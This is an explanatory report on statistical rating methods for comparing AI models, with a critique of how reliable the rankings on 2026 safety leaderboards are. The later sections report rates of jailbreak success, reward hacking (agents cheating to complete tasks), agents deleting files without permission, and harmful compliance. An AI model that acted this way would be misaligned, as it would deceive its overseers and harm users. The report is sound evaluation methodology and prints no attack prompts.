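Failure rates are easy to compare when every model gets the same prompts. In a live contest, however, some models may face better attackers than others, and on a voting site such as Chatbot Arena, models meet different rivals. Chess has the same problem, because beating ten beginners is weaker evidence of skill than beating ten grandmasters. Chess organisers deal with this by using *ratings*, which are numerical estimates of competitors' strength based on their contest results and the strength of their opponents.

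### The Elo update

The best-known system is named after Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, and the US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960. It first predicts the result of a contest from the two ratings, R(X) and R(Y). The *expected score* of competitor X against Y is:

E(X) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((R(Y) − R(X))/400) )

A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Competitors with equal ratings each expect 0.5, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. After the contest, X's rating moves towards the actual score, S(X):

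new R(X) = R(X) + K × ( S(X) − E(X) )

K sets the step size. Chess commonly uses 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players.

Suppose X has a rating of 1,600, Y has 1,500 and K is 32. X's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. If X wins, it gains 32 × 0.36, or 11.5 points, and Y loses the same number. If Y wins, it gains 20.5 points and X loses the same number. The change is larger because Y was less likely to win.

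### Why order and step size matter

Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose X and Y both start at 1,500, X wins the first five games and Y wins the next five. With K at 32, Y finishes 50 points ahead. Y's wins earned more points than X's did because X had the higher rating before most of them. If Y had won the first five instead, X would finish 50 points ahead.

A smaller K reduces this problem. With K = 4, Y would finish only 1 point ahead. But a smaller K also makes ratings slower to reach the right level. With K = 4, a model whose true lead is 200 points would be only about 125 points ahead, on average, after 100 games. With K = 32, ratings reach the right level quickly, but the gap between two equally good models keeps fluctuating, typically by nearly 80 points either way, however many games they play.

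In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how the order of games affects Elo ratings for language models. They simulated 1,000 games between two models and put the same results in up to 10,000 different orders. The better model's lead was stable when it won 60% of the games, but when it won only slightly more than half, the ranking from a single order was unreliable, especially with a large K. The average rating stabilized after about 100 orders.

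Human votes on 400 prompts showed the same pattern. One Flan model beat another by 64% to 36%, and its lead held for every setting tested. Votes between two Dolly models split 51% to 49%, and their ranking depended on Elo's K-factor and the order of the votes.

Averaging Elo ratings over many orderings of the same games removes the effect of order but not the chance variation in the results. A model that wins 51% of games in the long run will still lose most of a set of 1,000 about a quarter of the time. Averaging also doesn't make ratings converge faster when K is small. In one simulation by Boubdir and colleagues, the first model beat the second 51% of the time, and the second beat a third 75% of the time. With K at 1, the second model was rated 20 points above the first even after they averaged the ratings over 100 orderings. With K at 16, the first model led by 7 points.

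*When Elo Lies* (2026) reports similar problems with ratings based on Codeforces, a programming contest site. A model's rating could change drastically depending on the order of its submissions, the choice of contests or the randomness of its answers. The paper recommends a fixed order, a fixed set of contests and several runs.

### Fitting all the votes at once

The *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, uses the same relation between ratings and winning chances, but it treats each competitor's strength as fixed. With θ for strength, the probability that i beats j is:

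p(i beats j) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)) )

Multiplying θ by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points. If i beat j in wᵢⱼ contests, the *likelihood* of all the results is the product, over every ordered pair of competitors, of

p(i beats j)^wᵢⱼ

The analyst chooses the strengths that make this product as large as possible. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the order of the games doesn't affect the estimated strengths. The method also has no K to set.

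If there are only two models and X beats Y in 60 of 100 votes, the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. With more models, a computer searches for the strengths at which each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

The method can compare two models that have never met. If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the method predicts that X beats Z 69% of the time. Singh and colleagues explain that this relies on *transitivity*, the assumption that a model that beats Y will also beat the models Y beats. The contests must also link all the models. If one group of attackers tests only X and Y, and another tests only Z and W, no calculation can place all four models on one scale.

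Chatbot Arena started with Elo in May 2023. LMSYS, which ran the site at the time, reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that the ratings varied considerably and that no value of K made them stable enough while still letting new models rise quickly. LMSYS averaged ratings over 1,000 random vote orders, then switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, when it had more than 130,000 votes.

Elo suits chess because players improve or decline, and because organisers can update ratings after each game without looking up every earlier one. Neither reason applies to votes on AI models. The operator has every vote in one place, and a model with fixed weights does not improve or decline, so an old vote is as informative as a new one.

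The change hardly affected the order of the models. It mainly narrowed the confidence intervals, which had been too wide because LMSYS calculated them from the shuffled Elo ratings. According to LMArena, the site's published ranking software still fits a Bradley–Terry model, but it calculates intervals from a formula instead of a bootstrap and reweights the votes so that models with fewer contests are treated fairly.

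### Ratings that carry their own uncertainty

Elo treats every rating as equally precise. In *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, Mark Glickman (2000) calls this Elo's fundamental weakness. His Glicko system gives each player both a rating and a *rating deviation* (RD), which is the standard error of the rating.

Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, gives the update for a player with rating r who scores sⱼ against opponents j:

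1/RD′² = 1/RD² + q² Σ g(RDⱼ)² Eⱼ(1 − Eⱼ)

r′ = r + q × RD′² × Σ g(RDⱼ)(sⱼ − Eⱼ)

Here q is ln 10/400, and Eⱼ is the Elo expected score with the rating difference multiplied by g(RDⱼ). The factor g(RD) = 1/√(1 + 3q²RD²/π²) is close to 1 when the opponent's rating is known precisely and falls as that rating becomes more uncertain.

Suppose a new model with a rating of 1,500 and an RD of 350 beats an established model with a rating of 1,500 and an RD of 50. The new model gains 175 points, and its RD drops to 248. The established model loses only 5 points, because one loss to an unknown opponent is weak evidence of its strength. Under Elo with K at 32, both ratings would have moved by 16 points.

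The RD grows again with time. After each rating period, such as a month, the system replaces RD with √(RD² + c²), up to a limit of 350, where c depends on how quickly players' abilities change. If c is 35, an RD of 50 grows to about 121 after ten periods without a game.

This growth in RD can be useful for AI models too. A model with fixed weights doesn't get out of practice, but attackers invent new techniques, and developers can change a hosted model without notice. If nobody has attacked a model since June, its resistance to November's attacks is uncertain, and a growing RD would reflect that. Glicko-2 also tracks how erratic a player's results are and makes larger rating changes after a run of surprising ones, which could help detect an unannounced change to a hosted model.

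*TrueSkill*, which Microsoft developed for matching players on Xbox, handles teams and games with more than two sides. Each player has an estimated skill μ with uncertainty σ, and performance in one game varies around the player's skill with a standard deviation of β. The chance that X beats Y is:

Φ( (μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(2β² + σ(X)² + σ(Y)²) )

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. A team's skill is the sum of its members' skills. A safety contest could use this sum when several people work together on an attack.

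### How precise a rating gap is

A rating gap is only another way to write a win rate, so its precision follows from the square-root rule. If X beats Y with probability p, the gap is:

gap = (400/ln 10) × ln( p/(1 − p) )

The slope of this curve shows how far the gap moves when p changes slightly. It is 400/(ln 10 × p(1 − p)). The standard error of a win rate from n contests is √(p(1 − p)/n), and multiplying the two gives:

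SE(gap) = 400 / ( ln 10 × √( n p(1 − p) ) )

With 100 contests at even odds, the standard error is 35 points, so the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 68. With 1,000 contests, it is plus or minus 22. Glicko gives nearly the same result. After 100 even contests against opponents whose ratings are well known, a new model's rating deviation (RD) falls from 350 to 35.

The top models are often closer together than this. A model that wins 51% of votes against a rival is only 7 points ahead, and it would take about 9,500 votes between the two for the interval to exclude zero.

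Since November 2025, LMArena has printed a *rank spread* beside each model's position. To calculate it, LMArena counts one model as ahead of another only if their intervals don't overlap. For ten models with independent, equally precise ratings, this rule is stricter than an ordinary test but more lenient than a Bonferroni correction, so a rank spread doesn't guarantee that the whole table is right.

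### An attack as a contest

An attempt to break a model can count as a contest that the attacker wins if the model does the unsafe thing. The formula for the gap still applies, with p as the attacker's success rate, but attacks on safe models rarely succeed, so p(1 − p) is tiny. It is about 0.003 at a success rate of 0.3%, compared with 0.25 at even odds, so estimating the gap with the same precision takes about 84 times as many attempts.

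| Success rate of attacks | Attempts for ±68 points | Attempts for ±22 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 280 | 2,800 |
| 3% | 860 | 8,600 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 0.3% | 8,400 | 84,000 |

As with failure rates, the precision of these ratings depends on the number of successful attacks. An attack success rate of 1% over 2,500 attempts gives about 25 successes, as does a rate of 0.3% over 8,400 attempts.

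These numbers are for the gap between one model and an attacker. The gap between two models is less certain because both models' failure rates contain error. If the same attackers succeed in 30 of 10,000 attempts on one model and 50 of 10,000 on another, the gap is 89 points, plus or minus 79 if the attempts are independent. Comparing the two failure rates directly gives almost the same evidence against a tie, so converting them into ratings adds no information.

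Converting results to rating points can make a difference look more solid than it is, however. On the invented board, A failed on 6 of 200 prompts and B failed on 10. A therefore leads by 92 rating points, which would be an impressive lead in chess. Even with pairing, the 95% interval is plus or minus 129 points, so it includes zero.

Bradley–Terry also gives an infinite rating to a model that no attack has broken, because it estimates the odds of a successful attack as zero. Glicko gives a finite rating because every new model starts with a rating deviation (RD) of 350, but when no attack has succeeded, that rating depends heavily on the starting assumptions. The model's failure rate is much easier to interpret in this case. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 independent attacks succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about 0.3%.

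Ratings are more useful when the attackers differ in skill. A contest's operator can estimate a strength for each attacker as well as for each model, so that a model isn't penalised for facing the best attackers. LMArena has extended both Bradley–Terry and Elo to contests in which each side may have several parts. An operator could use this extension to estimate separate strengths for the attacker and the technique they use.

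### Comparing the systems on real votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov-chain method on two sets of human votes. The Chatbot Arena set had 244,978 match-ups between 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 per model. The SLAM set had 2,858 match-ups between 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

They first looked for sets of three models in which the first won most of its votes against the second, and the second won most of its votes against the third. Then they counted how often each rating system ranked the three in that order. To test prediction, they fitted each system to 75% of the votes and compared its predicted wins with the actual wins in the other 25%, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement.

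| System | Triples kept in order, Arena | Triples kept in order, SLAM | Prediction score, Arena | Prediction score, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The differences on SLAM are too small to mean much. The percentages are consistent with a total of 120 triples, in which case Bradley–Terry leads Elo by five.

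Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo, although it scored high at predicting the Arena votes. Its predictions varied most across 100 settings of K, and on SLAM, two runs that each averaged over 10,000 orderings of the comparisons still ranked the same two models differently. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven sets of votes and Bradley–Terry for most others. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* adds that Bradley–Terry could make a newer model with few contests look stronger than it should.

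The case against Bradley–Terry on uneven data isn't fully convincing. The paper attributes Bradley–Terry's lower score partly to overestimating very strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But a Bradley–Terry fit matches each model's total wins in the data it uses, so it shouldn't badly overestimate a model with 16,000 results overall. The errors may come from particular match-ups or from how the researchers fitted the model. For a newcomer with few votes, a wide interval shows the same uncertainty as a large RD, if readers look at it.

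### When two votes change the leader

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes an analyst would have to remove to change the top of a leaderboard. Because trying every possible subset would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the votes with the largest contributions and refitted the ratings to confirm that the order had changed. This check ensures that any reversal the method reports is real, though the method can still miss a fragile ranking.

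On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, GPT-4-0125-preview and GPT-4-1106-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to two far weaker models, Vicuna-13b (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (45th). Such upsets change Bradley–Terry ratings the most because a vote's effect is proportional to how surprising the result is.

| Contest | Who judged | Results removed to change first place | Share |
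|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| US professional basketball | None needed | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.2% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.2% |
| MT-bench | AI models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Men's professional tennis | None needed | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
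| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The Chatbot Arena result is less alarming than it sounds, because the two leaders must have been practically tied. GPT-4-1106-preview had taken part in more match-ups than any other model, so two votes can't have moved its rating much. A confidence interval for the gap between the two leaders' ratings would have shown how close they were.

The shares are also hard to compare between large and small contests. In a head-to-head contest with n votes, removing about 1.96 × √n of the leader's wins erases a lead that is only just significant. That is about 2% of 10,000 votes but only 0.2% of a million, so small contests look more robust on this measure. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was the most robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions, but its small size probably contributed.

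The method is most useful for checking whether a lead depends on suspicious votes. Confidence intervals are calculated as if the votes were honest samples of people's preferences, so they don't account for manipulation. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million changed the top ranks, and another in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. The operator of an attack contest could likewise find the few successful attacks that decide first place and have people check whether they were graded correctly.

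### Rankings that change with the prompt

A single rating also assumes that a model is equally strong on every kind of prompt. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, let each model's strength vary with the prompt:

θᵢ(x) = aᵢ + bᵢ · x

Here, x describes the prompt, aᵢ is the model's general strength and bᵢ is how much each feature of the prompt helps or hurts the model. They fitted this to ten models from a set of about 140,000 Arena votes, with ten tags for categories such as code and creativity. Then they calculated 95% rank intervals from the differences in strength between models.

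Many of the rank intervals were wide. For prompts tagged only as problem solving, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first, but its interval ran from 1 to 8. A few results were much clearer. Grok-4 ranked first on a mix of tags for creative work and tenth, which was last, on a mix for complex coding, and each interval contained only that one rank. An overall rating would hide this difference, and that rating would change if users sent more coding prompts.

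They also studied prompt length, using five models and an older set of about 55,000 votes. For prompts of fewer than 14 tokens, GPT-4-1106 was certainly first and Vicuna-7b certainly last. From 1,127 tokens upwards, any of the five could have held any position, because the data and the assumed linear effect of length couldn't separate them.

The category intervals have marginal coverage, which applies to each interval separately, so about 5 of the 100 in the single-category tables could miss the true value. Many real prompts have several tags, so the estimates for single-tag prompts depend on the effects of tags being additive.

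A safety contest could use attack types instead of prompt categories. One model may resist long conversations designed to wear it down but fail on requests hidden in code, while another does the opposite. Their overall ranking would then depend on which attack type was more popular during the contest.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval around a rating assumes that the rating model is right and that the results are independent. More votes make the interval narrower even if neither is true.

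The rating model is wrong when results form a cycle. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 60% of the time, with 1,000 votes per pair. Bradley–Terry gives all three the same rating, with gaps of zero, plus or minus 18 points, but each head-to-head record implies a gap of 70 points. An operator can detect this error by comparing predicted and actual win rates for each pair. Cycles may be uncommon in votes on AI models, since Daynauth and colleagues found no statistically significant inconsistency in either of their two datasets. They may be more common in attacks, because a trick that works on one model can fail on another that is weaker overall.

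Ratings can also be hard to compare when models have faced different opponents. When Chatbot Arena began rating two versions of GPT-4 separately, the March 2023 version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS couldn't tell whether users really preferred the older version, because the site had retired it in June. It had never faced the newer models, and the users and their prompts might have changed since. LMSYS put it back online, and after about 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

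Bradley–Terry can correct for stronger opponents only if the data identify each opponent. If two models are equally safe but one faces attackers rated 200 points higher, the odds of a successful attack on that model are 3.2 times as high. An operator who pools all the attackers under one name would report a spurious 200-point difference in safety.

Votes from the same person are not independent either. Suppose 20 users each cast 50 of the 1,000 votes between two models, and votes from the same user have a correlation of 0.05. The design effect formula for clusters of prompts then gives a variance 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as large as with independent votes, so the interval grows from plus or minus 22 points to about plus or minus 40. The correlation could be much higher among attackers who reuse the same trick. A bootstrap that resamples whole users would account for this.

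### Relative and absolute safety

Bradley–Terry estimates only the differences between competitors' ratings. Adding 100 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so the operator has to fix the scale arbitrarily. Chatbot Arena did so by setting Mixtral 8x7B's rating to 1,114.

A top rating doesn't show that a model is safe. On one leaderboard, the leader might fail 0.1% of the time and its nearest rival 1%. On another, the leader might fail 50% of the time and its nearest rival 91%. Both leaders would be rated about 400 points above their rivals.

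The size of a gap also depends on what counts as a contest and how ties are scored. For A and B, treating each prompt as an attack gives the 92 points above. An operator could instead compare the models directly, counting a win for A when only B fails. B alone failed on 6 prompts, A alone on 2, and the other 192 were ties. Without the ties, A leads by 191 points. If each tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as on Chatbot Arena, A leads by 7 points. All three calculations use the same 200 prompts, so rating gaps from boards with different rules aren't comparable.

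Ratings can also hide a decline in safety. If attackers succeed against the top model 0.3% of the time, its rating is about 1,009 points above theirs. Suppose a new technique makes the attackers 400 points stronger against every model. The top model would then fail about 2.9% of the time, nearly ten times as often, but no model's rank would change. If the operator keeps the average of the models' ratings fixed, the published ratings wouldn't change either.

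Ratings are useful for ranking models by how well they resist attacks when different attackers test different models. When every model gets the same fixed list of prompts, an operator doesn't need ratings, because failure rates are comparable and easier to understand. A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs an absolute failure rate against stated attacks, as does a bank with a limit on how often its assistant may help with fraud.

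A live contest can both compare models and measure how often each one fails if the operator also runs a fixed, private set of reference attacks on every model. The ratings would compare the models across all the attackers, and the failure rates on the reference attacks would show whether a later version of a model fails less often.

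## Which differences on current safety leaderboards hold up

Six public leaderboards ranked AI models by safety in 2026. On nearly all of them, the best models clearly differ from the worst, but most models ranked next to each other have scores too close to tell apart. The scores and sample sizes below come from the operators or from news reports. The standard errors, p-values, cutoffs and worked examples are this report's calculations unless a source is named.

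### Most pairs differ, but few neighbours do

The *Alignment Leaderboard*, which accompanies *Pressure Reveals Character*, has the most thorough published statistics of the six. Claude Opus 4.5 grades each model's behaviour from 1 to 5 in each of 904 scenarios, and a 4 or 5 counts as a pass. The operators give each score a 95% interval and a second, usually wider interval that accounts for clustering within categories of behaviour. They compare models with paired tests on shared scenarios and apply a Bonferroni correction.

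Of the 276 pairs among the paper's 24 models, 216 (78%) differ significantly after the correction. The other 60 are probably the pairs with the closest scores. In the paper's table of scores, exactly 60 pairs are 0.18 points apart or less, so the smallest statistically significant gap is probably about 0.19 points.

Only two of the 23 gaps between neighbouring models are that large. GPT-5.2, in third place, leads Claude 4 Sonnet by 0.20 points, and GPT-5 Mini, in fifth, leads Gemini 3.0 Pro by 0.28. At the top, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's lead over Claude 4.5 Opus, 90.0% against 89.9%, is a difference of one scenario. Rank also depends on which score is used, as Grok 4.1 is eighth by pass rate but would be eleventh by average score.

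Scenarios about the same behaviour probably resemble one another, and the paper doesn't say that its 276 tests allowed for this. If this clustering doubled the variance, the smallest certifiable gap would rise to about 0.26 points. About 194 pairs would still differ by at least that much, but only one of them, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3.0 Pro, would be adjacent in the ranking.

Readers can also rank the models on each of 37 behaviours, but these rankings rest on much less evidence. The operators aim for 32 scenarios per behaviour, which they say gives 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. The paper's 904 scenarios average only 24 per behaviour, which lowers the power to about 70%. Both figures assume a single test at the 0.05 level. After correcting for 276 pairs of models, 80% power would require about 84 scenarios per behaviour.

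Three of the top four models are Claude models, and so is the grader, Claude Opus 4.5. To check for favouritism, the operators had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro grade about 450 of the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 rated Claude models 0.34 points above the others, but the two outside graders rated them 0.39 points above. After adjusting for how generously each grader scores, the operators estimated the bias at 0.01 points.

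That is reassuring, but 450 transcripts are too few to measure a bias that precisely. If one transcript in eight came from a Claude model, as on the leaderboard, the margin of error would be nearly 0.3 points either way. A bias of that size could reverse some of the gaps that are significant in the paired tests, and the published intervals would not reflect it.

### A clear leader and a crowded middle

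On Arena's December board of 15 open-weight models, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small came first with a failure rate of 3.6%, according to 凤凰网. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was second with 8.4%. Each rate comes from running 735 requests five times each, and a model that complies with a request once will probably comply with it again.

In the worst case, every model responds to a given request the same way all five times, so the five runs provide no more information than one. Each model then has 735 independent results. The standard errors are 0.69 points for Inkling and 1.02 for Kimi, which gives 1.23 for the difference if pairing is ignored. The 4.8-point gap is 3.9 times that, for a p-value of about 0.0001. This is below the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.00048 for all 105 pairs of models, so the difference is still significant after correction.

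Five runs of each request give more information than one. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied with 44.2% of requests on one try and 68.3% within five tries. If the chance of compliance varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a common assumption for rates, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.53 between runs of the same request. The averages for all 15 models, 15% and 28.8%, imply nearly the same correlation. By the design effect formula, each model's 3,675 runs are then equivalent to about 1,200 independent ones, and Inkling's lead is 4.9 standard errors. The lead would remain significant after the correction even if similarities between requests nearly doubled the variance.

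The rankings in the middle of the board are much less certain. The news report gives rates for only three models, but the overall average limits what the other twelve rates can be. These twelve average about 14%, and none can be below 8.4%. At rates near 14%, two models have to differ by about 5 points to be significantly different after correction in an unpaired test. At most four of the twelve gaps between neighbours from second place to fourteenth can be that large without pushing the average too high. If pairing halved the variance, up to five gaps could be large enough, so at least seven would still not be statistically significant.

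The board also compares types of harm, with the models complying with 18.9% of requests for help with fraud and 11.6% for cyberattacks. All 15 models got the same requests, so the sample size for this comparison is the number of requests, not the number of runs. If each of the three main types supplied about 245 requests, the difference would be at least 2.3 standard errors, even if every model reacted to each request in the same way. That makes the difference fairly solid as a single comparison.

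The definition of a failure could change the order more than sampling error does. In 29.5% of cases, a model took an action before refusing. That is about twice the average failure rate, so a grader who counted these cases as failures might rank the models quite differently. Arena describes the board as a preview and plans to test closed models in the same way.

### Scores from real sessions

The highest scores on Arena's October 2026 Alignment Index included 87.9, 83.2 and 82.7. Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions, or about 3,300 per model if it divided them evenly.

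If a score is the percentage of sessions without a failure, which is the simplest assumption, the gap between 87.9 and 83.2 has a standard error of 0.86 points. The gap is therefore 5.5 standard errors wide, more than the 3.8 needed to pass a Bonferroni correction for all 351 pairs of models. The gap between 83.2 and 82.7 is about half a standard error. Detecting a true difference that small with 80% power would take about 89,000 sessions for each of the two models, almost as many as Arena used for all 27.

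The larger gap is less certain than it looks because the effective sample size may be smaller than 90,000 sessions. Arena gives recent sessions more weight on its board for agents' performance. Suppose the Alignment Index does the same, and a session's weight halves every month over six months of steady traffic. The effective sample size would then be only about 47% of the actual number of sessions, and the 4.7-point gap would equal only 3.7 standard errors, just short of the corrected cutoff. Several sessions from the same user would weaken the evidence further. If the index combines several kinds of failure into one score, the standard-error formula for a simple percentage no longer applies.

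Arena's own confidence intervals would be better than any of these estimates. The company's policy is to report them with its scores and show any ties they imply. It also flags some models with few results. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a sister board for programming, marks two of its top 15 models as preliminary.

If Arena's Alignment Index uses the same randomly assigned sessions as its performance board, the models faced comparable users on average, though models that joined at different times may still have faced different tasks.

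However, random assignment doesn't make sessions equally long. If users work longer with capable models, those models have more chances to do something wrong. In one week, agent sessions on Arena averaged about 16.5 tool calls. An agent that deletes a file without permission once in 1,000 calls would do so in 1.6% of sessions of that length and in 3.2% of sessions twice as long. Publishing the failure rate per tool call alongside the rate per session would show whether session length affects the ranking.

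### Twenty-five scenarios

Gray Swan tests 20 models for *reward hacking*, which means cheating to complete a task. A model's score is its average rate of cheating over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios are set in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In a scenario with only five runs, one extra instance of cheating raises a model's average by 0.8 points. The 0.3-point gap between the two models is therefore smaller than the effect of a single run. (Some scenarios must have more than five runs, since an average over 25 scenarios with five runs each would always be a multiple of 0.8%.)

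Gray Swan does publish confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. Assuming the same precision for every model, here is how far some of the others are from GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Model | Reward-hacking rate | Gap from GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard error of the gap | Certified among 190 pairs |
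|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.3 points | 1.2 | no |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 3.3 points | 1.8 | no |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 7.2 points | 2.4 | no |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 13.3 points | 3.0 | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 50.1 points | 4.3 | yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 62.0 points | 4.2 | yes |

The gap to Gemini 4 Neon would be significant if it were the only comparison, but it is smaller than the roughly 3.65 standard errors required after correcting for multiple comparisons. The four open-weight models, at 16.6% to 44.1%, all clearly differ from the leader. At the other end, the 12-point gap between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is also not significant after the correction.

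Faisal concludes that the intervals are wide but the pattern is clear. That is right for the broad pattern, in which a few models rarely cheat and others cheat about half the time. But the data can't establish the order of the seven best models, all of which come from OpenAI and Anthropic, or which of those two developers has the safer agents.

These calculations may also count too many models as clearly worse than the leader. If a model either always or never cheated on a given scenario, each score would rest on 25 independent results, and only Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would be clearly worse. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is too narrow for that extreme case, unless Gray Swan calculated it from individual runs without allowing for the choice of scenarios. An interval calculated that way would support only the narrow claim about these 25 scenarios.

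A model's rank also varies across Gray Swan's 17 benchmarks. Google's newest models trail on reward hacking, but Faisal notes that they were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

### Millions of attempts by a few thousand people

The 5.7 million attempts in Gray Swan's November contest, Hazard Hunt, came from 4,508 testers, 3,329 of whom never broke a model, so the data are more limited than the number of attempts makes them look. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

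If all attempts were independent, the overall success rate of 2.8% would have a standard error of 0.007 percentage points. That is far too small, because some testers succeeded and others never did. If everyone had made the same number of attempts and the 1,179 successful testers were equally good, the standard error would be 0.07 points, and the 5.7 million attempts would be equivalent to about 56,000 independent ones. Real testers differ more than this, so the equivalent number of independent attempts is probably lower.

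The number of people who broke a single model may be small. Each model faced about 219,000 attempts on average, so a 0.3% success rate is roughly 660 successes. If each successful tester broke GPT-6.1 Terra 25 times, those successes came from only about 26 people, and the rate's standard error is about 20% of its value.

If every model has the same relative error, two success rates must differ by a factor of about 2.9 to be significantly different after correcting for all 276 pairs of the 24 ranked models. The best and worst rates differ by a factor of 38, well above that threshold. But at most three pairs of neighbours in the ranking can reach it, because the 23 ratios between neighbours multiply to 38, and four ratios of 2.9 would multiply to about 70. The figure of 25 successes per person is a guess, which Gray Swan could replace with the real count for each model.

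### When the weights decide the order

The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis covers 56 models. Four of its five tests are public, and the company built the fifth to check whether models still refuse harmful requests under common kinds of attack. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals.

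The size of that extra weight can change the order. Here are two invented models:

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 96% | 90% |
| Harmless requests answered | 80% | 95% |
| Score with 2/3 of the weight on refusals | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| Score with 3/4 of the weight on refusals | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Model P leads only if refusals get more than 71% of the weight. Both weightings in the table favour refusals, and neither is obviously wrong. The ranking also depends on the kind of average. With 73% of the weight on refusals, P leads by the ordinary average, but Q leads by the harmonic average, which penalises a model more heavily for one low rate.

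The order of P and Q depends on how bad a wrongly refused request is compared with a wrongly answered one, so no amount of testing can settle it. One model ranks higher under every weighting only if it has lower rates of both errors, which readers can check by comparing the two rates separately.

The score also has ordinary sampling error. If R is the refusal rate, C is the rate of answering harmless requests and w is the weight on refusals, then:

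SE(score)² = w² × SE(R)² + (1 − w)² × SE(C)²

Suppose the five tests contained 1,000 harmful and 500 harmless requests. If refusals carried three quarters of the weight, the standard errors would be about 0.65 points for P and 0.75 for Q. The difference would have a standard error of 1.0 point, so P's lead of less than a point could easily be due to chance.

Comparing all 56 models means testing 1,540 pairs. At this precision, two scores would have to differ by about 4 points to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, if the analysis is unpaired. Even if the 56 scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100, neighbours would be only 1.8 points apart. A larger benchmark or a strong benefit from paired analysis would lower the 4-point threshold, but the index is probably still too imprecise to establish the order of most neighbours.

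Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models locally, without separate safety filters, to match what a motivated attacker would face. This is a sensible way to measure misuse, but a gap between a closed model and an open one may come from a filter rather than the model itself. A company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter would get a different comparison.

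### If someone repeated the search

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranks four models by the calculated cost to an attacker of finding a *universal jailbreak* with FAR.AI's tools. A universal jailbreak is an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model.

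| Model | Estimated cost to break |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,000, none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,000, none found |

If $58 is an average and every attack has the same small chance of working, the cost would vary widely between attackers. One in twenty would succeed after spending about $3 or less, and one in twenty would still not have succeeded after spending $174.

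The average is more stable because it depends on how many of the attacks work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports about 1,500 attacks and hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two weaker models. If 200 independent attacks worked on a model, repeating the search with new attacks of the same kind would typically change the model's estimated cost by only about 10%. But many of the attacks resemble one another, so the true variation is larger.

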